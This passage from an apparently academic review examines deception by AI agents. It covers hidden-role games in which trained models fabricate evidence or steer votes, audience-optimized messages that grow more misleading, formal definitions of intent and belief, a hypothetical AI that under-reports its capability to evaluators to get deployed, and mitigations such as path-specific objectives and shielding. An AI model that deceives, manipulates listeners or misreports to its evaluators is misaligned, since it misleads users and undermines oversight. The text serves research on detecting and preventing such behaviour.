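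In both Among Us projects, the prompt assigns the role of impostor. Milkowski and Weninger say that deception can then arise from the goal without an explicit instruction to deceive. But telling a model to avoid detection in a well-known game of lying differs little from telling it to lie. Its training data may also contain human discussions of how to play.

### Payoffs without a secret role

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, studied tasks that give agents a reason to mislead without casting them as villains. Groups of language-model agents negotiated, set prices, shared computing time or passed work down a chain. The study covers 15 kinds of failure, three of which bear most directly on deception and manipulation:

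- An agent early in a chain of work omits, distorts or invents information to raise its own payoff. Later agents act on its report, so coordination appears successful.
- A negotiator knows the other side's constraints and chooses its offers to extract as much as possible.
- Sellers keep prices high without any explicit agreement.

Only the misreporting agent necessarily deceives anyone. It meets all three conditions of the information account: it has information that the later agents lack, its goal differs from theirs, and they can't check its report because they see only what the previous agent passed on. The negotiator may exploit its private information without saying anything false.

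Huang and colleagues fixed the agents' prompts, roles and objectives and changed one feature of the interaction at a time. In the task about computing time, for instance, they varied the fee for a guaranteed place in the queue. This is a good way to separate the effect of a payoff from that of a role, because if agents mislead more when only the payoff changes, their roles can't explain the increase.

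The agents often exploited one another even after warnings to behave fairly, if nothing in the environment enforced the warnings. Huang and colleagues emphasise how closely these failures resemble those of human markets and organisations. The agents may have worked out which behaviour would be rewarded, or they may have continued a familiar story about sellers and negotiators, and the resemblance fits both explanations equally well. Rewarding behaviour unlike anything people do in such a setting would help distinguish them.

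### Rewarding crewmates for changing minds

Sarkar and colleagues used reinforcement learning on the messages themselves. They trained a small language model (1.5 billion parameters) to play Among Us on grids of three to six rooms, with four crewmates and one imposter. In each discussion, every player spoke twice, using up to 20 tokens (words or parts of words) each time.

A crewmate that learns only from winning gets little help in learning what to say. It may accuse the right player and still lose because nobody else listens. Sarkar and colleagues therefore asked every living crewmate before and after each message whom it would vote out. They added up the probabilities that the crewmates gave to the true imposter and paid the speaker the change:

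*B* = Σ_k P_k(true imposter)

speaking reward = *B* after the message − *B* before it

Suppose three crewmates assign probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 to the true imposter, a total of 1.2. After a crewmate sends a message, the probabilities are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.8, a total of 1.8. The speaker earns the increase of 0.6. Imposters trained with the same formula but the opposite sign, so an imposter would have lost 0.6 for that message.

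Crewmates also trained to "listen", which meant predicting the imposter from what they had seen and heard. The training software had access to the imposter's identity, but the crewmates did not.

The original influence reward paid an agent for changing others' behaviour in any direction. This reward pays a crewmate only for moving others towards the right answer. It still doesn't require the crewmate to tell the truth, as three cases show when Green is the imposter:

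- A crewmate saw Green kill someone and says so. The others become more suspicious of Green, and the speaker earns a reward.
- A crewmate merely suspects Green but claims to have seen Green leave the room with the body. If the others are equally convinced, the speaker earns exactly as much.
- A crewmate truthfully reports that innocent Pink was near the body. The others become less suspicious of Green, so the speaker loses reward for an honest report.

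Sarkar and colleagues report that the trained crewmates often made up whatever evidence was most likely to persuade the others to vote out the imposter. Such a lie is dishonest about what the speaker saw, but under Ward and colleagues' definition it can still be truthful about who the imposter is, because the listener ends up acting as if it knew.

It is less clear that the speaking reward taught the crewmates to lie. Sarkar and colleagues note that small models may fail to recall what they saw. The training also rewarded the model for predicting its next observation, and a side effect was that its messages resembled observations. A made-up sighting of Green leaving a room could come from this part of the training. Counting false sightings with and without the speaking reward would settle the question.

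The gain in performance is clearer, though most of it came from the listening task. Untrained models won less than 20% of games as crewmates. Training on the game's reward alone helped, but the crewmates still struggled to identify the imposter. Even when they started from a model that could already do this, they lost the ability and voted almost at random. Adding the listening task raised the win rate sharply, and adding the reward for influencing others through speech raised it a little further. Models trained with the complete method won about twice as often as those trained on the game's reward alone.

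The listeners had some protection against manipulation because they learned from the true answer, which no speaker could alter. If invented sightings stopped helping to identify the imposter, a learning crewmate could discount them. "I saw Green leaving" might then come to mean only "I suspect Green", and the listener would no longer falsely believe that the speaker had seen Green leave. But one crewmate in each game had a fixed policy and could not adapt.

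Sarkar and colleagues froze that crewmate because, when all the crewmates learned together, they sometimes took the shortcut of saying nothing and voting out whoever spoke, which was always the imposter. This worked almost perfectly until an imposter learned to keep quiet too.

In later rounds of training, crewmates played against imposters that had learned to beat them. The crewmates' win rate settled between 51% and 56%. The imposters learned to copy the way crewmates talk and to accuse someone else, and crewmates who had not seen the murder sometimes believed them. Imposters without this training did the same, but to a lesser extent, probably by imitating the players who spoke before them. Training therefore seems to have strengthened a tactic the language model already had.

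### Rewarding a traitor for steering votes

Zhang and colleagues more directly separated training for winning from training for influence. In six hidden-role and clue games, they first rewarded language models only when the models' side won. Training was unstable. In Werewolf, the average reward reached 0.88 but ended at about 0.38.

They also tried this in Avalon, training one fixed role at a time, and only the Assassin clearly improved. If its side fails to win through the missions, the Assassin can still win by identifying Merlin, a hidden member of the other side. The trained Assassin gave short, agreeable replies during the game and focused its effort on that guess. The Minion, whose success depends more on concealment and persuasion, did not improve steadily. As with the red players in Rescue the General, a reward for winning was not enough to teach this role reliably.

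Zhang and colleagues then rewarded an agent for influencing other players in One Night Werewolf, where the Minion knows who the Werewolf is and wins if the Werewolf escapes. The Minion picked an innocent player and earned a reward when others voted for that player and spared the Werewolf. The table shows the increase between the first and last 20 steps of training, apparently in percentage points.

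| Model | Votes for the chosen player | Votes that spared the Werewolf | Wins for the Werewolf's side |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | 28.7 | 36.5 | 48.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.8 | 12.2 | 16.5 |
| GLM-4-9B | 5.8 | 3.4 | 5.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 3.2 | 3.4 | 6.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.1 | 3.3 | 4.1 |

All five models improved, and so did each of four separate runs of Qwen2.5-7B, by between 7.0 and 26.3 points on the first measure. The Minion knows that its chosen player is innocent, so steering votes towards that player usually means deceiving the voters in the broad sense. But the other players' models stayed fixed throughout training, so although the experiment shows that the Minion learned what persuades them, it doesn't show whether this would still work if they learned too.

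The Minion's role already specified which side to help, so training added skill. Qwen2.5-7B wrote much longer messages as it improved, but DeepSeek-7B improved more with only a moderate increase in length, so length can't be the whole explanation. Zhang and colleagues concede that a message may succeed through evidence, confidence, repetition or some quirk of the model receiving it, and that their measure doesn't distinguish these. They also warn that rewarding influence alone may produce agents that persuade effectively without making anyone's beliefs more accurate.

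### Competing for an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), the models had no secret role and were explicitly told to be truthful. They wrote sales pitches from real product descriptions, campaign statements from real candidate biographies, or social media posts from real news articles. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 simulated people, who each read two competing messages and chose one.

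El and Zou trained two models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. One method, rejection fine-tuning, trained the model on the messages that most of the audience preferred. Another, text feedback, also trained it to predict what each audience member thought. They then used GPT-4o to check the models' messages for false or harmful content.

The table shows results for text feedback. A gain of 5 points means that the trained model beat the original in 55% of comparisons.

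| Task | Model | Gain in points | Misleading messages before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | 7.78% | 5.53% |

"Misleading" here means misrepresentation in the sales task and disinformation in the other two. It increased in five of the six rows. The exception was Llama on social media, where disinformation fell even as the model's posts became more popular, so a model's posts can become more popular without containing more disinformation.

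The abstract makes the trade-off look simpler than it is. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. Both figures are for Llama, but the sales gain comes from rejection fine-tuning and the rise in deception from text feedback. The 14.0% is also a relative increase, from 2.28% to 2.60% of pitches. For elections, the abstract combines Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's rise in disinformation.

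Some of these changes are small enough to be chance. On the 1,024 items per task that El and Zou set aside for evaluation, Llama's misleading sales pitches rose from about 23 to 27. If one treats the two sets of messages as independent samples, only Qwen's rise on social media, from about 17 posts to 49, is well beyond two standard errors, while Llama's fall on social media is about two standard errors. The best evidence for a general effect is that most measures moved in the same direction, including separate ones for populist rhetoric and encouragement of harmful behaviour.

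The audience could not punish false claims because it saw only the messages, never used the product, and did not learn from earlier mistakes. Earlier sections identified this kind of target as the easiest to exploit, and an audience that could check claims might have trained the models differently. In a separate test, human participants preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons. This confirms that the pitches became more persuasive, but it doesn't show that false claims persuaded anyone.

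One of El and Zou's examples suggests another explanation. The original model's pitch for a watch case did not mention the material. After text feedback, the model described the case as silicone, a detail missing from the product description. If audiences like detail, training will produce more specific claims, and some will be wrong even if false claims are no more persuasive than true ones. *AI Deception* distinguishes deception from hallucination, in which a model produces unfaithful content without gaining from its effect on the reader. To tell which occurred here, researchers could compare how often the audience chose pitches with true and false details of the same kind.

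Text feedback produced more disinformation than rejection fine-tuning for Qwen on social media (4.79% against 3.97%) but less for Llama (5.53% against 6.64%), and El and Zou describe the two methods' average effects as similar. These results give little support to the idea, which the belief-modelling account might suggest, that text feedback leads to more deception because it teaches a model to predict the audience's thoughts.

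### Judging deception without another language model

Many of these results depend on using one language model to judge another's messages. El and Zou checked their judge against human evaluators. Milkowski and Weninger compared Gemini's labels for types of deception with two people's labels on 50 statements. Gemini agreed with the human labels 86% of the time, while the two people agreed with each other only 73% of the time. Part of the difficulty is therefore that the categories are hard to apply, which a better judge would not fix.

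Zhang and colleagues also collected ratings of complete Werewolf games, and the ratings favoured the trained models. They say that invited human participants gave the ratings, but they repeated the analysis without games in which Qwen3.7-Plus was the opponent because it overlapped with what they call the "scalable evaluator". This suggests that Qwen3.7-Plus supplied some of the ratings.

Games can avoid the problem because the software records what happened. A program can compare an impostor's claim to have been in Medbay with its recorded position, and check whether the impostor had received information that contradicted the claim. Sarkar and colleagues' surveys of the crewmates before and after each message show whether the message made them more suspicious of an innocent player. Researchers could combine these records to identify false statements that misled someone, though vague statements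 would still need human judgement.

The same records could help separate the causes of deception. Researchers could put one model in an invented game with unfamiliar rules, so that it had no human play to imitate. They could then vary whether the prompt assigns a secret role and whether misleading others increases the model's reward, and count false statements before and after training on that reward. They would also need larger models than those trained in these experiments, which had at most 14 billion parameters.

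## Must deception be intended to count?

Narrower definitions of deception require an intent to mislead, in addition to a false statement that another player acts on. Researchers can find the false statement and the other player's response in a game's records, but not the intent. A policy learned by trial and error has no obvious beliefs or intentions, so researchers either define those terms by what an agent does or leave them out of their definition of deception. Their choice affects which of the agents described so far count as deceptive.

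### Belief and intention as tests of behaviour

Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2023), in *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games*, start from the philosopher Thomas Carson's account, on which deceiving someone means intentionally causing them to have a false belief that one does not share. The three later developed the idea with Tom Everitt in a longer paper, *Honesty Is the Best Policy*. They define each part of Carson's account by comparing what an agent does with what it would have done in a slightly different game:

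- Belief: an agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed the proposition to be true, and would have acted differently had it observed it to be false.
- Intention: an agent intends an outcome if, were that outcome guaranteed, it would be content with some alternative policy.
- Deception: a signaller deceives a target about a proposition if it intentionally causes the target's decision, the target believes the proposition although it is false, and the signaller does not believe it.

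The test for intention separates aims from side effects. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money and also destroys Alice's car. Bob intended to get the money, because he would not light the fire if he were going to get the money anyway. Destroying the car was a side effect, since he would still light the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

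The definition of deception excludes two kinds of cases in which one agent innocently misleads another. In one example, a submarine honestly signals where a minefield is, but noise garbles the message. The sender wanted to influence the receiver's course but did not intend to mislead it. In the other, a tennis umpire whose view is 99% accurate wrongly believes that a ball was in and calls it in. The call gives the player a false belief that the umpire also holds.

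### Applying the tests to the weak signaller

In the original war game, nine in ten signallers are strong. At equilibrium, every signaller defends and the target attacks only after a retreat. Suppose the signaller is weak and the proposition to test is "the signaller is strong".

1. The target believes it. The target holds back, as it would after seeing that the signaller was strong, and it would have attacked after seeing that the signaller was weak. The belief is false.
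2. The signaller intends the target to hold back. It averages 2.9 by always defending and 2.8 by being honest. If the target were certain to hold back, honesty would earn it 3, so it would be content to be honest.
3. The signaller does not believe the proposition. To believe it, the signaller would have to act differently on seeing that it was weak, but it defends either way.

All three conditions hold, so the bluff is deception. Sahbane and colleagues reach the same conclusion, but their last step contains a slip. They write that the signaller does not believe it is *weak*, but the condition concerns the target's false belief that the signaller is *strong*. Their sentence is still true under the test, because a signaller that always defends does not act on its weakness either. It therefore has no belief about its own type under the test, even though it can observe that type. The algorithm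 in their paper checks the correct proposition, so the slip does not affect their results.

The third condition is also easier to meet than it looks, because a signaller that has seen it is weak meets it whatever its policy. To count as believing it is strong, the signaller would have to act differently from how it acts on seeing that it is weak, which is impossible when it has seen that it is weak. The condition therefore only excludes signallers that might be mistaken, such as the umpire.

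### Cases that the three conditions get wrong

The target in the war game counts as believing that the signaller is strong, even though it knows that one signaller in ten is weak. It would count as believing this just as fully if only 51% of signallers were strong, because it would still hold back. Ward and colleagues accept that treating belief as all-or-nothing may measure deception less precisely than a continuous scale would.

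This definition can count an honest agent as deceptive. Suppose crossing a bridge is worth 5 to a traveller if the bridge is sound and −20 if it is broken, and the traveller thinks there is a 10% chance that it is broken. Crossing is then worth 2.5 on average. Another agent, which wants the bridge to itself, openly charges a toll of 3, and the traveller turns back. The bridge is sound, and the traveller would have paid the toll and crossed if it had known this. The traveller therefore meets the test for believing that the bridge is broken, because it acts as though the bridge were broken and would have acted differently on seeing that it was sound. The toll-taker intended the traveller to turn back and does not believe that the bridge is broken. All three conditions hold, although the toll-taker has misled nobody. The definition must also require that the signaler caused the false belief,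 not just the decision.

The test for intention has a different problem with bluffs that an agent makes only some of the time. When three signallers in ten are strong, weak ones bluff 3/7 of the time at equilibrium and earn 1 on average whether they bluff or retreat. The 2024 definition of intention counts only the smallest set of outcomes that would have to be guaranteed for the alternative to be as good. Retreating, the honest alternative, is already as good as bluffing without any guarantee, so the smallest set is empty and, by this definition, the signaller intends nothing by bluffing. The same is true of an ideal poker player with a hand that it sometimes bluffs and sometimes gives up.

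Ward and colleagues also give a purely behavioural version of the test, in which an agent intends an outcome if it changes its policy once the outcome is guaranteed. The occasional bluffer passes this test, because a weak signaller that was sure to escape attack would always retreat. They prove that the two versions agree for an agent that always plays optimally and chooses a policy only when it is strictly better than the alternatives. A player indifferent between bluffing and not bluffing does not meet the second requirement. For equilibrium bluffs, the behavioural version seems closer to what people mean by intention.

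The 2024 paper also corrects a problem with the 2023 definition, which followed Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner in saying that an agent intends the best possible outcome of a variable it influences. For example, a video recommender that earns reward while a user's screen is on may do best if the user falls asleep with the app running, which it cannot bring about. Under the 2023 definition, the recommender intends this outcome but not the viewing it actually causes. Under the 2024 definition, an agent intends an outcome only if its decision caused that outcome, according to its own model of the world.

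### Definitions that do not require intention

Ward and colleagues' 2022 definition avoids these problems because it depends only on whether the target would act differently if it could see the relevant fact. It therefore covers SmartVault, where an AI reports a diamond's position in coordinates that nobody can read and leaves a human guessing as a side effect. It classifies the honest toll-taker correctly but misses a toll-taker that also lies about the bridge.

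A definition that requires intention can still count an AI as deceptive when the AI doesn't know the truth. In the intelligence-report game, an AI withholds a report it has not read so that a human will not launch missiles. A definition based on honesty would exclude this case, but the AI meets the 2023 conditions whenever an attack is coming. It intends the human not to launch, and the human acts as though there were no attack. The AI doesn't act on a belief that there is no attack, since it would withhold the report even if it knew that one was coming. The conditions require only that the AI not hold the false belief itself, which is a weaker requirement than knowing that the belief is false.

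In their 2023 survey, *AI Deception*, Park and colleagues define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in others as a means to some outcome other than the truth. An AI meets this definition if it regularly behaves in ways that tend to create false beliefs and this behaviour results from optimising for something other than truth, whether or not the AI has beliefs or goals. They argue that debates about definitions offer little comfort if AI systems are undermining trust across society.

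This approach can identify deception in true statements. In Hoodwinked, the text-based murder game, language models playing the killer often said how sad it was that a victim had died. Such statements made players who had not witnessed the murder less likely to identify the killer. Park and colleagues consider this deceptive because it consistently misleads others in a way that helps the killer. A program that counted only false statements would miss this kind of deception.

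The definition has two weaknesses. First, "as a means" and "results from optimising" are different requirements. A language model that repeats common misconceptions because it learned to imitate human text meets only the second, since the reader's false belief is not a means to anything. The survey includes such imitation, so in practice it seems to apply the looser requirement. Second, a pattern is visible only after the behaviour has recurred. An agent that behaves honestly until one decision matters enough to lie about would not show a pattern in time to prevent the harm, unless its developers had observed copies of it in many similar situations.

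### Five cases compared

The table applies the three approaches to cases from earlier sections. The 2022 paper classifies SmartVault, and Park and colleagues discuss poker and models assigned the role of killer. The other entries are inferences from the definitions and the published results.

| Case | Intention required (2023) | No intention required (2022) | Regular pattern of false beliefs (Park and colleagues) |
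|---|---|---|---|
| SmartVault | No: the AI gains nothing from the human's guess | Yes | Probably not: the human knows that the coordinates are unreadable |
| Poker bluff | Yes, if the player would stop bluffing once a fold was certain | Usually, but it may miss a bluff if the bet also changes whether calling is worthwhile | Yes, if it recurs, though a well-informed opponent is not wrong on average |
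| Evolved robots | Not for one robot, but arguably for the evolving population | Unclear: the robots may not have been at an equilibrium | Yes for false signals, less clearly for concealment |
| Green in Rescue the General | Unknown: nobody tested what green was trying to achieve | Unknown: nobody solved the game | Possibly: green's actions tended to mislead, but it is unclear whether this helped it |
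| Model told to play an impostor | Yes for a successful lie, if the model would stop lying once it was safe | Only if the players' policies are at an equilibrium | Yes |

SmartVault shows the clearest disagreement. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if the graph contains a path from its decision, through that outcome, to its reward. SmartVault has no such path through the human's guess, so the AI cannot intend that guess, whatever probabilities and payoffs the designer chooses. The guess may still meet the test for a false belief. If the human guesses that the diamond is there when it isn't, they are acting as though it were there and would have guessed differently if they had seen the empty vault.

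The evolved robots show that the answer can depend on what counts as the agent. A single robot could not change its policy even if its rivals were certain to stay away from the food. But the population does adapt, since selection against lighting up near the food weakened as other robots stopped responding to the light. This roughly meets the test for intention, though it seems odd to say that a population intends anything. Park and colleagues avoid this difficulty, and their examples of deception include simulated organisms that evolved to play dead during a test meant to remove the faster-replicating ones.

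Green's behaviour is the hardest to classify, because Aitchison and colleagues measured only how its actions should change an observer's belief about its role. Researchers could retrain green in a version of the game where nobody can shoot it. If green then stopped looking like a member of another team, its misleading movements were probably a way to avoid being shot. If it still looked like one, they may have been a side effect of harvesting trees.

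### What the tests require in practice

The same question arises for any agent trained by reinforcement learning. "It would choose another policy" could mean that the finished agent behaves differently in the altered game, or that a new agent trained in that game learns a different policy. In the war game, these two readings lead to different conclusions. A trained signaller does not see the target's policy before it moves, so it would go on defending even if the target had stopped attacking. A new signaller trained against a target that never attacks would learn to be honest, so the bluff counts as intended only under the second reading.

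Ward and colleagues apply the first test to CoinRun, a video game where an agent avoids obstacles to collect a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers put the coin directly in front of the trained agent, it ignored the coin and kept running to the end, so it had not intended to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in many places stopped running to the end in the same test, so it had intended to get the coin. The test works here because the agent can see the coin, whereas the signaller cannot see what the target will do.

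Both tests also depend on which alternative policy the researchers choose for comparison. The bluff in the war game is intended relative to honesty, but it would not count as deception if the comparison were a policy of always retreating. Even if the target were certain to hold back, always retreating would earn only 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 3 = 2.1, which is less than the 2.9 from bluffing, so relative to this policy the signaller does not intend the target to hold back. Honesty is the natural comparison here, but in a game with hundreds of moves and no messages, it may be unclear which policy is honest.

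The amount of computation is another obstacle. Sahbane and colleagues check every setting, meaning every combination of chance events. Their first game has two settings and their second has six. Because the check covers them all, it finds every deception in those games without false alarms. They acknowledge that checking every setting may be impossible in larger games and suggest sampling settings at random, but a sample could miss a deception that an agent uses only in rare circumstances.

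Language models make some of these tests easier, because researchers can describe a changed situation in the prompt. Ward and colleagues told GPT-4 to make a user say "banana". It kept hinting at the fruit if the user mentioned an apple but stopped once the user had said "banana", so it intended the user to say the word. But the method can fail. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, then refused the same request when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had translated the instructions in order to teach the user to make explosives. A likelier explanation is that the added sentence did more than tell GPT-4 what the user already knew, and also drew attention to what the text was about.

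In a game, researchers can avoid this problem by fixing the votes so that the impostor is always spared, whatever it says, without telling it why. They could then run enough rounds for the impostor to notice and see whether it stops lying. If it kept lying, it might be acting out the role rather than trying to survive.

### Honesty and truthfulness

Much of the disagreement is about whether an agent should be judged by what it knows or by what is true. Park and colleagues call a model truthful if its outputs are true, and honest if its outputs match its internal representation of the world. Ward and colleagues use "truthful" more broadly in their 2022 paper, for a signaller whose target acts as though it had seen the facts. A killer that expresses sorrow over its victim is truthful in the first sense but not in the second. The mistaken umpire is honest but not truthful in either sense.

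Truthfulness is easier to measure than honesty in Park and colleagues' sense, because an evaluator can compare statements with the facts. Testing honesty requires finding out what a model represents internally, and in 2023 they described the methods for doing this as preliminary. They also warn that training a model to be truthful could make it better at deception, since a more accurate picture of the world would help it understand its opponents.

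In the war game, an agent could satisfy a rule of honesty by avoiding evidence. Suppose the signaller must act on what it honestly believes its type to be, but can choose whether to look at its type first. If it looks, it has to retreat when weak, and it averages 2.8. If it never looks, it can sincerely assume that it is strong, since it is strong nine times in ten. It then defends every time and averages 2.9, while the target's average falls from 1.0 to 0.9. Both averages are the same as if the signaller had bluffed.

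The 2023 definition does not count this as deception. The signaller acts as though it were strong and would have retreated if it had seen that it was weak, so it believes it is strong and is merely mistaken, like the umpire. A test of truthfulness would detect the problem, because a target that could see the signaller's type would attack one time in ten. A designer who requires honesty instead would also have to check whether the agent avoids evidence it could easily have obtained.

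### When players disagree about the game

All these definitions are harder to apply if the signaller and the target have different ideas of what game they are playing. Ordinary influence diagrams assume that everyone knows the true game, knows that the others know it, and so on. *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) drops this assumption and gives each agent its own diagram of the game, along with beliefs about the other agents' diagrams.

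Their example is an AI being evaluated before release. Its capability is high with probability 0.1 and low otherwise, and it can report either. It gets 1 if the human deploys it and −1 if not. The human can see the AI's capability and is testing its honesty, so wants to deploy it only if its report is true. But the AI thinks the human is testing for dangerous capabilities and will learn about them only from its report. It therefore always reports low capability and expects to be deployed every time. The human rejects it whenever its capability is high, so it averages 0.8 instead of the 1 it would have averaged by reporting honestly.

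The AI tries to deceive the human but fails, because the human never has a false belief about the AI's capability. The AI's intention makes sense only in its own diagram, where a low report gets it deployed. In the true game, a highly capable AI is rejected if it makes the same report. A single shared diagram cannot represent both facts, so it cannot represent an attempt to deceive someone who knows more than the deceiver realises.

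Nash equilibrium also works poorly in this setting. It allows the AI to expect a human who, according to the AI's own beliefs, is acting irrationally. Foxabbott and colleagues instead solve the game from the deepest level of belief upwards:

1. The AI thinks that the human expects a truthful report. Such a human would deploy any AI that reported low capability.
2. The AI's best response is always to report low capability.
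3. The real human predicts this, checks the AI's actual capability, and deploys the AI only if its report is true.

The framework could also describe a target that has not yet adapted to a signaller's new policy, which the 2022 definition cannot do. In the war game with three strong signallers in ten, the target's diagram would contain a signaller that is always honest, while the true game would contain one that always defends. Trusting the signaller is then the target's best response according to its mistaken diagram, though trusting earns only 0.3 on average. Foxabbott and colleagues do not define deception in their framework. A definition would have to specify whose diagram to use for each condition. The signaller's own diagram seems right for judging its intention, but the true game determines whether the target's belief is false.

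## Can the incentive to deceive be removed without removing useful influence?

A designer with a definition of deception, even an imperfect one, can train agents against it, but this training can also remove useful influence. A signaller that gains nothing from what others decide has no reason to deceive them, or to teach, warn or coordinate with them. Sahbane and colleagues compared a method that removes this gain with one that keeps it and rejects deceptive policies. Other researchers have left agents free to influence each other and changed the consequences of misleading someone.

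### Cutting the path to the target's decision

A path-specific objective removes an agent's reward for effects it has through a chosen causal path. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) developed the idea in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* for single agents that could gain reward by interfering with something they should leave alone, such as a user's political beliefs. It is hard to specify which beliefs a recommender system should be rewarded for, so the designer removes any reward for changing them.

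In a simple example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns a reward of 1 and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, and the agent can push the person into a river. Ordinary training teaches the agent to push the person and take the short path. Under the path-specific objective, the training software calculates each action's reward as if the person had stayed put. The short path then earns nothing, so the agent takes the long one.

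The agent still responds to where the person is. When Farquhar and colleagues made it act at random a tenth of the time, it sometimes knocked the person into the river by accident, and then took the short path because it was clear.

More generally, the method scores an action *a* by

value of *a* = return from *a*, if *Z* had developed as it would under *ā*

where *Z* is the part of the world that the agent should not exploit and *ā* is a default action. The designer can estimate *Z* by simulating a trusted policy, by predicting how *Z* usually changes, or by freezing it at its current value.

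In the war game, *Z* is the target's decision. Sahbane and colleagues delete the arrow from the signaller's move to that decision during training and substitute a decision that doesn't depend on the move. Suppose the substitute target holds back with probability *h*:

- A strong signaller expects 1 + 2*h* from defending and 2*h* from retreating, so it defends.
- A weak signaller expects 2*h* from defending and 1 + 2*h* from retreating, so it retreats.

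The signaller is therefore honest whatever the value of *h*, and the trained agent did learn to play honestly.

This success depends on payoffs that make each type prefer the move that reveals it. If defending were worth 1 to both types, the same method would produce a signaller that always defends, and a real target would still spare weak signallers. The signaller would then mislead the target without having an incentive to do so. The method would not change the AI's unreadable reports in SmartVault either, because there is no path from the human's guess to the AI's reward for it to cut. Path-specific objectives therefore rely on the narrow form of the influence account, in which an agent deceives as a means to a reward, and they fail when deception is a side effect.

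Farquhar and colleagues recognise this gap. They say that removing the incentive makes an agent safe only if *Z* is stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to do harm. They also tested the path-specific objective on a simulated recommender system whose users become more interested in whatever it shows them. It slowed the drift in users' preferences, with little loss of accuracy and less than 15% more training time. But preferences still drifted, as they did even when recommendations were random. A target that learns from a signaller's moves is probably unstable in the same way, since anything the signaller does regularly will change what the target expects.

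The method also requires an estimate of what the target would have done otherwise. Farquhar and colleagues explain that experiments alone cannot provide this estimate when effects unfold over several steps. A designer needs further assumptions, which are easier to justify in a simulator than with people.

### A game that can be won only through influence

Sahbane and colleagues' second game shows what the method can lose. A signaller sees a number (0, 1 or 2, each equally likely) and sends a report to a target, which bets on the number. The signaller earns something whenever the bet is right. One time in ten, at random, it would earn more if the target bet on the next number up (with 0 following 2). Only the signaller knows when this is the case.

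The table uses illustrative payoffs of 1 for a correct bet and 2 for the profitable wrong bet. The target bets on whatever number the signaller reports.

| Signaller's policy | Signaller's average | Target's bets that are right |
|---|---|---|
| Always report the true number | 1.0 | 100% |
| Report the next number when that pays more | 1.1 | 90% |
| Report at random | 0.4 | 33% |

The target does best to follow the reports even if it knows that one in ten is false, because it would be right only a third of the time if it ignored them.

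Here the signaller's whole reward depends on the target's bet. Once the path-specific objective cuts that path, every policy gives the signaller the same reward, so it learns nothing and its reports may as well be random. The target would then do much worse than with the deceptive signaller, which tells the truth nine times in ten. Ward and colleagues' theorem that a truthful signaller is best for the target applies to this game, but it does not imply that a signaller with no incentive to deceive is better than one that sometimes deceives.

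### Checking each policy for deception

Sahbane and colleagues' alternative, shielding, leaves the signaller's reward intact and restricts which policies it may adopt:

1. Start from a reference policy that is known to be safe.
2. Look for a policy that earns more.
3. Check whether the new policy deceives the target, using the 2023 definition that requires intention.
4. If it passes, make it the new reference. Otherwise, keep the old one.

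| Training method | War game | Betting game |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | Deceptive, highest payoff | Deceptive, highest payoff |
| Path-specific objective | Best honest policy | Not deceptive, but learns nothing |
| Shielding | Best honest policy | Best honest policy |

The signaller loses little by being honest in the original war game. When only three signallers in ten are strong, honesty even gives it a higher payoff than the equilibrium with bluffing, as long as the target knows that the signaller cannot bluff. A developer could therefore have a selfish reason to shield an agent, if others can verify the shield.

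Both games last a single step, the target's policy is fixed, and the check has to cover every combination of chance events. The fixed target matters most. A signaller that sends random messages deceives nobody while the target ignores them, but it may start to deceive if the target begins to respond. If both agents are learning, a policy that passed the check may need checking again when the target's policy changes.

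Shielding also has the faults of the definition it uses. It may block an honest toll-taker, and it can allow a signaller that avoids finding out its own type. It can also allow the bluff if the reference policy is always to retreat. Sahbane and colleagues note that the method needs a safe policy to start from, and that nobody knows whether it reliably converges to a good policy.

### Rewarding accurate beliefs

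If deception works by changing what a listener believes, a designer can penalise an agent directly for the false beliefs it causes, which is the reverse of the Bayesian belief manipulation bonus. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* measures how far the listener's beliefs are from the truth after a conversation. Of the measures tested, this one best matched human judgments of deception, and using it as a reward signal substantially reduced deceptive dialogue.

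The war game shows why such a penalty need not remove useful influence. Suppose the signaller loses *w* times the probability that the target assigns to the wrong type. If signallers have been honest so far, the target is sure that any defender is strong. A weak signaller that defends then gains 1 by escaping the attack and loses *w*, so any *w* above 1 makes the bluff unprofitable. A strong signaller can still defend, and the target still learns the signaller's type.

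The penalty also deters side effects, which path-specific objectives miss. In SmartVault, the human thinks there is a 50% chance that the diamond is there, so the AI earns 1 − *w*/2 for reporting unreadable coordinates and 0 for a plain report. The plain report is therefore better for the AI when *w* exceeds 2.

This remedy follows the belief-modelling account, but the training software has to model the listener, and the agent may not need to. Someone must know the truth and be able to measure what the listener believes. In a hidden-role game, the software can query each player about whom it suspects, as Sarkar and colleagues did. It may be unclear which beliefs to query in an open-ended conversation.

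### Punishing broken agreements in Diplomacy

Players can also discourage deception by responding to it. Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy*. Their agents agreed formal contracts about the next turn, rather than negotiating in English as Cicero does. Under one set of rules, two players could agree not to attack each other, and under another they could agree on exactly which moves each would make.

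The agents learned the game by imitating human play and then through reinforcement learning. Kramár and colleagues froze what the agents had learned and added procedures for negotiating. Agents that could make binding contracts won up to 2.5 times as often as agents that could not communicate, so influence was useful in this game.

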